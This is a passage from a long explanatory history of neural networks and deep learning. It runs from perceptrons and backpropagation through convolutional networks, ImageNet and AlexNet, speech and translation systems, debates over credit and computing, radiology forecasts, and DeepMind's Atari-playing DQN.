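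Rosenblatt encouraged some of this. His article announced a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", and suggested that perceptrons might one day read handwriting, obey spoken commands, translate speech and write abstracts of scientific papers. He also wrote that nobody should expect practical applications soon. Trained networks now do all four, but they have many layers and far more training data.

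### What one layer cannot compute

Exclusive-or is a slightly different task: output 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. No choice of weights u and v and bias c lets a single layer do it, because the four cases make incompatible demands:

1. Inputs 0, 0 must give 0, so c is zero or less.
2. Inputs 1, 0 must give 1, so u + c is above zero.
3. Inputs 0, 1 must give 1, so v + c is above zero.
4. Inputs 1, 1 must give 0, so u + v + c is zero or less.

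Adding the second and third lines gives u + v + 2c > 0. Since c is not positive, u + v + c must also be above zero, which contradicts the fourth line. No values of u, v and c satisfy all four lines, so the learning rule would keep adjusting them forever.

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, proved much more general results of this kind. An association unit that received both inputs could compute exclusive-or by itself, so they asked how much of the image a unit must cover. Exclusive-or is the two-input case of parity, the task of telling whether the number of active inputs is odd. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, an online textbook chapter, sets out their theorem that computing parity for n inputs requires at least one unit that receives all n.

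They also showed that a perceptron whose units each cover a small area can't determine whether a figure is in one piece. Their proof uses a long figure with two possible shapes at each end. The figure starts in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins them, but changing both ends leaves the figure in two pieces. No unit is wide enough to cover both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the perceptron's total add up. Each change alone must raise the total enough to classify the figure as connected. Both together raise it further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies that figure as connected too. This is the exclusive-or argument again, with the ends of the figure as the two inputs.

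Minsky and Papert reported that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and similar machines before *Perceptrons* appeared, mostly with disappointing results. The machines did well on very simple problems but deteriorated quickly on harder ones, and making them larger usually helped little. Many accounts nevertheless hold that the book killed research on neural networks. The sociologist Olazaran, who studied the controversy, argues that this view came from the rise of rule-based AI, whose proponents needed to justify their claim on the field's money and authority. The book's theorems did not rule out networks with more layers, and Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, pointed out that more than half of the book was about things perceptrons could do. He also admitted to "some hostility" behind the research, partly because he thought work on networks was wasting money and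 effort.

### Backpropagation

Adding a layer solves exclusive-or. One neuron in the middle can compute "or" and another "and", and the output neuron can subtract the second from the first. Training such a network was difficult because the examples give the right answer for the output but not for the neurons in between, called hidden neurons, so Rosenblatt's rule cannot correct them.

Backpropagation solves this by calculating how much each hidden neuron affects the loss. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described it as a forward pass through the network that computes the outputs, followed by a backward pass that computes the slopes. Backpropagation needs neurons with a smooth activation function, such as σ, because a neuron that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope.

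Here is one step on exclusive-or, with invented weights and no biases. The inputs are 1 and 0, and the right answer is 1. The weights from the first input to hidden neurons A and B are 0.4 and −0.4. The second input is 0, so its weights have no effect. The weights from A and B to the output neuron are 0.8 and −0.5.

1. Forward, hidden layer: A outputs σ(0.4) = 0.599 and B outputs σ(−0.4) = 0.401.
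2. Forward, output: the total is 0.8 × 0.599 − 0.5 × 0.401 = 0.278, and σ(0.278) = 0.569. The loss is ½ × 0.431² = 0.093.
3. Backward, output: the slope of the loss with respect to the output neuron's total is (0.569 − 1) × 0.569 × 0.431 = −0.106. Multiplying by what A and B sent gives the slopes for their two weights, −0.063 and −0.042.
4. Backward, hidden layer: multiplying −0.106 by the weights themselves shows how the loss responds to the outputs of A and B: −0.085 and 0.053. Each hidden neuron's own slope, output × (1 − output), is 0.240. The slopes with respect to their totals are therefore −0.020 and 0.013.
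5. The first input was 1, so these are also the slopes for its two weights.

With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent changes the four weights to 0.420, −0.413, 0.863 and −0.458, and the output rises from 0.569 to 0.584. If there were another layer below, step 4 would repeat, adding up the effects through all the neurons above.

The method is fast because it reuses each layer's results in the layer below. A backward pass takes roughly as long as one or two forward passes. Nudging each of the digit network's 23,860 adjustable numbers separately to measure its effect on the loss would take 23,860 extra forward passes per image.

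Rumelhart and colleagues trained one network to tell whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical. It solved the task with only two hidden neurons, but training took 1,425 passes through all 64 possible patterns, or 91,200 presentations. Another network learned family relationships, such as who was whose aunt, from two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. After training on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, it correctly completed the other four. Its hidden neurons came to represent properties such as generation and branch of the family, which the training data did not label.

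Papert was less impressed. He noted that a network in a contemporary experiment took 2,232 repetitions to learn exclusive-or, a task with four cases, and asked whether it was more remarkable that the machine learned at all or that it learned so slowly. He warned that all the new results were on toy problems and that networks "scale very badly". He was right about the slowness but wrong about scale, although it took more than twenty years for computers and data sets to become large enough to show this clearly.

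### Convolution and the cheque reader

The first convincing practical application was reading handwritten digits. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network on digits from post codes on letters that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. In *Deep Neural Nets*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes a companion paper from the same year as, to his knowledge, the earliest real-world use of a network trained end to end with backpropagation.

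The Bell Labs team had fewer than 10,000 training images, so it built knowledge about images into the network. In a convolutional network, each neuron in the first layer receives input from a small patch of the image, and neurons with different patches share the same weights, so together they detect one feature, such as an edge, anywhere in the image. For example, subtracting each pixel in the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 from its right-hand neighbour gives 0 1 0 −1 0, which marks where the ink begins and ends. If the ink moves one pixel to the right, the marks move with it, and the network doesn't need to learn the feature again in the new place. Further layers combine simple features into more complex ones and average neighbouring results, because the exact position of a stroke matters little.

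Sharing weights also reduces the number of parameters a network has to learn. In the 1989 network, 576 neurons that detected the same feature shared 26 parameters, including the bias. Without sharing, they would have needed 14,976. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters. Training took three days on a workstation. The network misread 3.4% of test digits. For handwritten digits, the error rate was 1% when the hardest 9% were left unclassified.

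LeCun and colleagues later compared many methods on the same 60,000 training digits, and their results show how much the built-in knowledge helped.

| Method | Test digits misread |
|---|---|
| One layer | 12% |
| Two layers of weights, 1,000 hidden neurons | 4.5% |
| Three layers of weights, 1,150 hidden neurons | 2.95% |
| Convolutional network | 0.95% |
| Standard support vector machine | 1.4% |
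| Best support vector machine | 0.8% |

The convolutional network made a third as many mistakes as the best ordinary network, with about a fifteenth as many adjustable numbers. This supports a remark in *Perceptrons* that learning at a significant rate "presupposes some significant prior structure".

The team then put the network into a cheque reader. Banks considered a reader worth buying if it could read half of all cheques with under 1% errors and pass the rest to people. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the new system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%, while its predecessor rejected 31%. American banks began using it in June 1996, and it was soon reading millions of cheques a day. It still relied on hand-coded routines to find the amount and to propose where one character ended and the next began.

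### Vanishing gradients

More layers should let a network build more complex features, but in the 1990s deep networks were often harder to train than shallow ones. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, identified a main reason for this in his 1991 diploma thesis.

In step 4 of the exclusive-or example, the slope shrank from −0.106 at the output to −0.020 at hidden neuron A. The calculation had multiplied it by a weight, 0.8, and by the neuron's own slope, 0.24. The slope of σ is never more than 0.25, and each further layer multiplies by another such number. If every weight is 1 and every neuron has the steepest possible slope, the signal falls as follows:

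| Layers passed through | Fraction of the slope remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.00098 |
| 10 | 0.00000095 |

After ten layers, less than a millionth of the slope is left, or about one part in 15 million with the example's factor of 0.192 per layer. The last layers learn at a normal pace while the first ones barely move from their random starting values, so the later layers receive nearly random features. Large weights can cause the opposite problem. If each layer multiplies the slope by 2, ten layers multiply it by 1,024, and training becomes unstable.

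Networks that process sequences have the same problem, because each time step acts as another layer. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory, a design that carries information forward mainly by addition, so the slopes shrink much less.

### Why other methods were preferred around 2000

Support vector machines were about as accurate as neural networks and easier to train. They separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and only the examples nearest the boundary determine its position. With a suitable formula for comparing images, the boundary can be curved. Once someone has chosen the formula and a few settings, training has one best solution, which standard methods reliably find. A neural network can end up with different weights on every run, and someone has to choose its layers, learning rate and starting values.

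The table shows that the best support vector machine was about as accurate on the digits as the convolutional network. The standard version had no built-in knowledge of images and would have done equally well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. It needed far more calculation per digit than the network, but a later variant needed only about 60% more. Many researchers saw little reason to accept the difficulties of training networks.

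Objects in photographs were harder to recognise than digits, and labelled photographs were scarce. In a widely used collection of 101 kinds of object, researchers typically trained on 15 or 30 pictures of each, so they designed the features by hand. A popular method from 2005 for finding pedestrians divided a picture into small squares and counted the directions of the edges in each. It turned a window of 64 by 128 pixels into 3,780 numbers, which a support vector machine then classified. These counts change little when the lighting changes or a person moves slightly, so the classifier did not have to learn from examples to ignore such changes. Designing features by hand suited small collections, but more data could improve only the classifier, because the features were fixed.

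Speech recognition and translation had also moved from rules to data without deep networks. From the 1970s a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek treated speech recognition as a matter of probability. Its systems looked for the sequence of words with the highest value of

probability of the sounds given the words × probability of the words

They estimated the first part from recordings, using hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a chain of unseen states that each tend to produce certain sounds. They estimated the second from counts of word sequences in text. This approach was dominant by the late 1980s, and the dictation software of 1997 used it.

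IBM researchers then applied the same idea to translation, training a system on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French. Such a system could avoid the Air Force program's mistake of translating "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". It needed no rules about biology, because the correct version is a far more common kind of phrase in English and so gets a higher probability. By 2007, Google had replaced a rule-based translation system with its own statistical one. Trained systems had by then beaten programmed ones in several fields, but most of the trained systems were not deep networks.

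### 2006 to 2011: the revival

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time. The first layer learned to model patterns in unlabeled images. The second layer then learned from the first layer's outputs, and so on, so no signal had to pass through the entire network at the start. The researchers then added the labels and adjusted all the layers together. The trained network misread 1.25% of the standard test digits without any built-in knowledge of images, against 1.4% for a comparable support vector machine. The gain was small, but it persuaded more researchers that deep networks could be trained, and the name "deep learning" spread with this work.

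Graphics processors made a larger practical difference. Manufacturers designed these chips to draw video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Neural networks consist mostly of the same kind of arithmetic. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported that a graphics processor trained some networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor. Training a network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks.

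In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used this speed to train an ordinary network with five hidden layers and 12 million weights. They used plain backpropagation and a steady supply of distorted copies of the training digits, and the network misread only 0.35% of test digits. They didn't use convolution or the 2006 method of layer-by-layer pretraining, so that method can't have been essential, at least for this task. With enough computing power, backpropagation could train a network of this depth even though the slopes shrank at every layer.

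In 2011 the same group used convolutional networks to win a contest in recognising German traffic signs. Its entry got 99.46% right, while the average person in the organisers' test got 98.84%. The networks trained on about 39,000 images of only 43 kinds of sign, though. The group also won a contest in recognising handwritten Chinese characters that year. Most computer vision researchers kept using hand-designed features until a network called AlexNet won the much larger ImageNet contest in 2012.

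### The dispute over credit

Cireşan worked at a laboratory directed by Schmidhuber, who has long argued that the best-known figures in deep learning take credit for other people's ideas. He mainly criticizes Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award. He points out that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained networks with several layers in Ukraine in 1965, that Seppo Linnainmaa published the modern form of backpropagation in 1970, and that Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with a convolutional structure around 1980. He also says that his own layer-by-layer pretraining of 1991 anticipated the work of 2006.

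The dates support much of this. Control engineers had the basic idea of backpropagation by the early 1960s, and Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 thesis and later applied it to neural networks. Rumelhart and colleagues credited David Parker and LeCun with independent discoveries but did not mention Werbos or the control engineers. Hinton has since acknowledged the omission. He says he never claimed to have invented backpropagation, only to have shown clearly that it could learn interesting internal representations. LeCun's papers did cite Fukushima, and the 1998 one also cited the control engineers.

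Some of Schmidhuber's claims rely on loose definitions, as when he counts the method of least squares, published in 1805, as the first neural network. But his stronger examples show that researchers had several of the main ideas decades before they had the computers and data to make them work well.

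## 2012 to 2017: why deep learning took over

In September 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a deep network, later called AlexNet, in a contest to name the objects in photographs. By the contest's measure, it got 15.3% of the test images wrong, while the best rival got 26.2% wrong. Over the next two years, most computer vision researchers switched to deep networks, and by the end of 2016 these networks had also replaced the leading methods in speech recognition and translation.

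### ImageNet and its contest

The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started building at Princeton University in 2007. Li had helped make the earlier collection of 101 kinds of object and noticed that algorithms did better with larger and more varied training sets. Few colleagues thought a far larger collection was worth the trouble. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far".

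Li's team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "German shepherd" comes under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". The team ran each category's names through several image search engines, in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian (Deng, Dong and colleagues, *ImageNet*, 2009). Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so people had to check every picture.

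The original plan for ImageNet had 40,000 categories, with 10,000 candidate pictures for each and three checks per picture. Li and Deng (2017) calculate in *Where have we been?* that one person checking two pictures a second would have needed 19 years without a break. The team instead paid 49,000 people in 167 countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

These workers sometimes made mistakes and often disagreed, so several of them voted on each picture. When one worker said that a picture showed a cat, the answer was right 85% of the time, compared with 69% for a Burmese cat. When all three of three workers said yes, the figures rose to 99% and 90%. The team therefore kept collecting votes until each picture reached a set level of confidence, which took more votes in harder categories. Other people checked a sample of the labels and found that 99.7% were right.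 By 2010 ImageNet had 14 million pictures in about 22,000 categories.

Li's team started an annual contest in 2010 to get researchers to use the collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains the rules. In 2012 contestants received 1.28 million labelled training pictures in 1,000 categories, including 120 breeds of dog, and then had to label 100,000 test pictures. Each picture had only one official label, but a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. To avoid penalising a system for naming the apple, the organisers allowed five answers per picture and counted the picture as correct if any answer matched the label. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which no answer matched. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

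In the first two years the winners combined hand-designed features with support vector machines. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

### Inside AlexNet

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with no hand-designed features. Its input was the raw colour values of a 224 by 224 pixel image, or 150,528 numbers. These passed through five convolutional layers and then three layers in which every neuron received the output of every neuron in the previous layer. The last layer gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network had 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights, about a thousand times as many as LeCun's 1998 digit reader.

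The neurons used a different squeezing function, or rather one that hardly squeezes:

f(z) = max(0, z)

A neuron of this type, called a rectified linear unit, outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise. With the older function σ, the training signal faded as it passed back through the layers. A rectified unit has a slope of 1 whenever its total is positive, so the signal then passes through it at full strength. On a collection of small images, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with an older S-shaped function.

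A network this large can simply memorise its training pictures, a failure called overfitting. Choosing one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, to settle 60 million weights. The Toronto team countered this in two main ways:

1. It enlarged the training set. The program cut a random 224-by-224 patch out of each 256-by-256 picture and sometimes mirrored it, which gives about 2,000 overlapping versions of every picture. It also varied the colours slightly, since a change of lighting doesn't turn a leopard into something else.
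2. It used a technique called dropout. At every training step, the program set the output of each neuron in two of the last three layers to zero with a probability of one half. A neuron could not rely on any particular partner being active, so it had to learn something useful in many combinations. After training, all the neurons took part, with their outputs halved.

The table lists the effects that the paper reports. Top-1 error counts only a system's first answer, so it is higher than top-5 error.

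| Ingredient | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Rectified units | Training about six times faster, in a smaller network |
| Each middle convolutional layer | About 2 points of top-1 error |
| Second graphics card, for a wider network | 1.2 points of top-5 error |
| Scaling each output by those of neighbouring features | 1.2 points of top-5 error |
| Overlap between the patches that pooling layers summarise | 0.3 points of top-5 error |
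| Averaging the answers for ten patches of each test picture | 1.3 points of top-5 error |
| Colour variation | More than 1 point of top-1 error |
| Random patches and mirroring | No figure; substantial overfitting without them |
| Dropout | No figure; substantial overfitting without it, but twice as many training steps |
| Averaging five networks | 1.8 points of top-5 error |
| Adding two networks pretrained on all of ImageNet | 1.1 points of top-5 error |

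These effects can't simply be added up, because the team usually measured each one with most of the others in place. But none of the measured effects comes close to the ten-point gap between AlexNet and its rivals. Some of the tricks later turned out to be unnecessary. The textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, from Dive into Deep Learning, leaves out the scaling step and the division between two cards as historical artifacts.

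The 15.3% error rate slightly overstates how well the method did, because it comes from averaging seven networks, two of which had trained on extra pictures. With only the contest's data, the error was 16.4%. A single network had an error of 18.2%, which would still have won by eight points. On a version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, a similar network had a top-5 error of 40.9%, against 60.9% for the best earlier method, so the advantage did not depend on the contest's choice of categories.

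Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which Nvidia sold to video game players for about $500 each. The network went through the training set about 90 times, so it processed more than 100 million pictures, counting repeats.

### The error rate to 2017

In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. The winners' top-5 error fell quickly.

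| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | 8 layers | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several deep networks, averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 22 layers | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | Up to 152 layers | 3.6% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | Several deep networks, averaged | 3.0% |
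| 2017 | Momenta and Oxford | Several deep networks, averaged | 2.3% |

Before 2015, adding layers to neural networks had stopped helping. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain network with 56 layers fitted even its training data worse than one with 20. In their design, ResNet, each small block of layers takes an input x, computes a change F(x), and outputs x + F(x). The slope of that output with respect to x is 1 plus the slope of F, so the training signal gets past a block even when the slope of F is close to zero. Long short-term memory had used addition for the same purpose in 1997.

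By 2015 the winning error rate was lower than the best human score, although that score came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had asked two people to take the test in 2014. The first practised on 500 pictures and then got 5.1% of 1,500 test pictures wrong, while GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same set wrong. The second practised on only 100 pictures and got 12.0% wrong. More than a third of the first person's errors came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, and another quarter from forgetting that a category existed. GoogLeNet instead had trouble with small or thin objects, photo filters, drawings and statues.

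The person had far less practice at the task. The test screen showed 13 examples of each category, 13,000 pictures in all, while the network had trained on 1.2 million. The person also had a lifetime of seeing, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure learning efficiency, but it shows that a system can have a low error rate and still learn slowly.

The scores also overstate how well the networks would do on new photographs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built another test set by following ImageNet's original procedure, and the networks' top-1 accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. Networks that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one too, so the progress was real.

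### Speech and translation

Deep networks also came into use in speech recognition at about the same time. Most systems in 2009 used hidden Markov models, with a separate statistical formula to measure how well a short stretch of sound matched each unit of speech. Researchers kept the Markov model and replaced the formula with a deep network. In 2012, groups from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published their results together. On a standard test of recorded telephone conversations, the change cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5% when both methods were trained on 309 hours of speech. Although deep learning used far more data than a child does, here it needed less than a sixth as much as the older method, which took more than 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%.

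A deep network reduced the error rate in Google's voice input service from 16.0% to 12.3%. Google put a deep network into speech recognition on Android phones in 2012.

In 2016, Google Translate switched from a statistical system, which translated a sentence in short phrases and fitted them together, to a neural network. The network used eight layers of long short-term memory to read the whole sentence and another eight to write the translation. Google asked people to rate translations on a scale from 0 to 6. From Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the new system closed 60% of the gap with human translators. From English to Spanish, it closed 87%. These percentages measure the reduction in the ratings gap, though Google described the overall result as a 60% cut in translation errors. The raters saw isolated sentences from Wikipedia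 and news sites. Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, later said that about 500 lines of code had replaced about 500,000.

### One method for many fields

Before 2012, techniques for describing the edges in photographs were of little use in speech recognition. Once image and speech researchers both used deep networks, an improvement in one field could help the other. Rectified units and dropout soon appeared in speech systems, and faster chips and better training software helped every field that used deep networks.

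Shared software made this easier. Krizhevsky published the code behind AlexNet, researchers at Berkeley released a program called Caffe, and Google and Facebook followed with TensorFlow and PyTorch. With the last two, a researcher describes the layers and the software works out the slopes for backpropagation. Students could then build networks in days that would once have taken a specialist months.

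Networks trained on ImageNet were also useful for other tasks. An older contest, PASCAL, required systems to find every object in a picture. Its main training set had fewer than 6,000 fully labelled pictures in 20 categories, too few to train a large network from random weights. Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley started with a network already trained on ImageNet and adjusted its weights on the PASCAL pictures. Their system beat the previous best score by more than 30%. The features the network had learned from a million photographs served as a prior for the smaller task, so that task needed much less data.

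Companies quickly began hiring deep learning researchers and buying their start-ups. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company with no product, and Google bought it within months for $44 million, according to Understanding AI. Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to run a new laboratory. In 2014 Google bought the London start-up DeepMind for a reported £400 million, and Baidu, the Chinese search company, hired Andrew Ng. A company could apply the work of one strong deep learning group to photographs, speech, translation and advertising, so it could justify spending more on salaries and computers than a single contest win would have warranted.

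### Why 2012?

Convolution and backpropagation were more than twenty years old by then, so something else must explain the timing.

Larger datasets seem to explain only part of deep learning's rise. In a note for a 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient", and even with 1.2 million pictures their network overfitted badly unless they took precautions. But every contestant had the same pictures, and the best system with hand-designed features got 26.2% wrong in 2012, slightly worse than the winner the year before. A large collection therefore did little for methods that could not learn their own features. The case for data is weaker still in speech recognition, where deep networks improved on the older method using the same telephone recordings from the early 1990s.

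Growth in computing power could explain the change in both fields. AlexNet needed about 1.4 billion arithmetic operations to process one picture and roughly three times as many to learn from it. Training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations in total. The two graphics cards performed about a trillion a second, which matches the reported training time of five to six days. A good workstation of the late 1990s might have performed 100 million a second, so training AlexNet on one would have taken more than 150 years, even if ImageNet had been available then.

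But fast chips alone were not enough, because more computing could not improve features that people had fixed in advance. In 2011 a team from the University of Amsterdam trained its support vector machines on a graphics processor. The team won the part of the ImageNet contest for locating objects, but its error rate in naming them was 31.0%.

Better training techniques contributed too, partly by saving computing time. If rectified units made AlexNet's training six times faster, then without them each run would have taken about a month, and the team had to try many designs. Andrej Karpathy estimated the value of later techniques by retraining the 1989 digit network with them, which cut its errors by about 60% without any additional training pictures. Several of those techniques, however, were easy to invent once people could run many experiments, and Cireşan's 2010 network had managed without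 most of them.

A public contest can change people's minds about a method. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Jitendra Malik, a prominent computer vision researcher and a sceptic, had told Hinton that he would have to win on the real photographs the field used. Cireşan's victories with traffic signs and Chinese characters had not met that standard. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, argue that much of the progress in object recognition came from researchers pursuing shared goals of this kind. The contest probably explains why computer vision changed within two years instead of ten, although speech recognition, which had its own established tests, changed without it.

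The evidence suggests that cheap computing determined when deep learning took over. Image recognition also required a much larger collection of photographs than anyone had before ImageNet, and the ImageNet contest made deep learning's success hard to dismiss.

### The hardware lottery

Nvidia designed its chips for video games, so neural networks may have won partly by luck. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Researchers can judge an idea only by running it, so if the machines of the day run it slowly, the idea itself looks like a failure.

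Neural networks are her main example. For decades, ordinary processors carried out instructions mostly one after another, which suited rule-based programs but not neural networks. In 2012 Google trained a network with a billion weights on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. A year later a Stanford group trained one of the same size on three machines with graphics processors.

Nobody planned for Nvidia's graphics cards to be used for deep learning. In 2006, Nvidia released CUDA, the software that lets its cards do general calculations, for scientific computing. Downloads fell for three years after 2009. When Hinton told Nvidia he had recommended its cards to a thousand researchers and asked for a free one, the company refused.

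Hooker is mainly concerned about the present. Chip designers now build for the arithmetic that deep networks need, so an idea that requires a different kind starts further behind than it would have in 2006. Developing a chip for it would take years and tens of millions of dollars, and few investors would pay for that before seeing results, which researchers can't get without the chip.

Her argument explains well why neural networks lost for so long. It is harder to test as an explanation of why they won, because nobody knows how the neglected alternatives would have performed on hardware made for them. Luck with hardware also can't explain everything. In the speech tests, deep networks beat the older method when both used the same recordings, and a slower computer would only have delayed that result.

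### "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described 2012 as part of a longer pattern in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He meant search and learning, which keep improving as computers get faster.

Sutton argues that available computing power seems roughly fixed over the few years of a research project, so the quickest way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the task. Researchers also find this satisfying. But computing gets much cheaper over a slightly longer period. The built-in knowledge then makes the system complicated and harder to scale, and a simpler method with more computing overtakes it. Sutton says this happened in chess, Go, speech and vision. He calls the lesson bitter because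 researchers in each field had put great effort into knowledge that eventually made little difference. He recommends building in only methods that let a system discover things for itself.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He objected that people were still building in knowledge, but in different places. For example, designers use convolution to build in knowledge about images, and a network that had to learn this knowledge would need far more data and computing. Engineers also choose each network's structure and prepare its training data. Brooks added that a person may need only a few examples where a network needs millions, that a brain uses very little power, and that chips were no longer improving at the old rate. The general method looks less impressive if one counts everything a solution requires, including human work and electricity.

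In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested the point about convolution by training the Vision Transformer, a network with very little built-in knowledge of images. When it trained only on the 1.3 million ImageNet contest pictures, it did a few points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on 300 million pictures, it did slightly better than they did. These results support both Sutton's view that the approach with less built-in knowledge wins with enough data and Brooks's view that built-in knowledge greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Brooks's point may matter more for a long time in fields where data stays scarce.

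### Forecasts after AlexNet

The AlexNet paper predicted that its results would improve just by waiting for faster graphics processors and bigger data sets. That came true within three years, although new designs such as ResNet also helped. In 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues wrote that people would soon need considerable effort, expertise and time to beat the best systems at this test. A year later, the networks had beaten the human error rate of 5.1%.

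Forecasts about jobs were less accurate. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten.

The early evidence seemed to support him. In 2017 a Stanford group trained a 121-layer network on about 100,000 chest X-rays and reported that it detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists. But in 2018 John Zech and colleagues tested similar networks on X-rays from hospitals whose images they had not trained on, and accuracy fell significantly in three of five comparisons. The networks could identify the hospital an image came from almost perfectly. Pneumonia was far more common among the patients at one hospital than at the others, so recognising the hospital helped the networks predict pneumonia in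 training but not elsewhere.

By 2025 the American regulator had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, and some matched or beat specialists at particular tasks. Demand for radiologists grew anyway. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. One reason is that radiologists do more than read images, which took up only about 36% of their time in a Vancouver study. Much of the rest went to procedures, teaching and discussions with other doctors. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans.

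Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Hospitals were still training radiologists at the end of 2026, when even his ten-year limit had passed. His narrower claim about images has held up for some kinds of scan, but students who chose radiology in 2016 despite his advice entered one of the best job markets in medicine.

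## 2013 to 2026: superhuman game players and the practice they needed

Games suit reinforcement learning because a computer can play them quickly and cheaply, and the score can serve as the reward. After 2013, researchers trained systems that beat leading human players at Go, Dota 2 and Stratego, usually with more practice than a person could get in a lifetime. Later work on simple video games cut the practice needed to about two hours for each game.

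### The Atari player

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), from DeepMind, introduced a network that used the screen image and the score to learn to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. A stronger version called DQN, for deep Q-network, appeared in *Nature* in 2015 and used the same design and settings for each of 49 games.

DQN's input was the last four screens, shrunk and converted to greyscale. Using several screens let it detect movement. After several convolutional layers, the network produced one number for each possible joystick action. This number, the action's value, estimated how many points would follow if the player took that action and played well afterwards, with later points counting slightly less. DQN usually chose the action with the highest value, but it sometimes moved at random because otherwise it might never have discovered better moves.

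Nobody knows the correct values in advance, so the training procedure builds a target from what happens next:

target = points just scored + 0.99 × highest value on the next screen

Suppose that in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the network gives moving left a value of 2.0 (the numbers are invented). It moves left, the ball breaks a brick worth one point, and the best action on the next screen has a value of 1.8. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.8 = 2.78. The estimate was 0.78 too low, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise it. Once it reaches 2.78, the action that led to this screen, which scored nothing, gets a target of 0.99 × 2.78 = 2.75. Credit for a point moves back through the game one step at a time, which is one reason the method needs so much practice.

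DQN also stored its recent play and trained on random samples from it, a technique called experience replay. After every four actions it trained on 32 stored moments, so it used each moment about eight times. Random sampling also mixes moments from many stages of play, whereas consecutive screens are nearly identical. DQN performed far worse when DeepMind switched replay off, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

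In 29 of the 49 games, DQN achieved more than 75% of a professional games tester's score, which DeepMind counted as human-level. It trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 38 days of nonstop play at 60 frames a second. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, so DQN had roughly 460 times as much practice.

A network trained on one Atari game could not play another well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning. DQN also failed in games where points were rare. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a room full of hazards to reach a key before scoring anything.

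More practice eventually overcame such failures. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of a standard Atari collection. But it trained on up to 100 billion frames per game. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts this to 52.7 years of play, which is longer than Atari games had existed.

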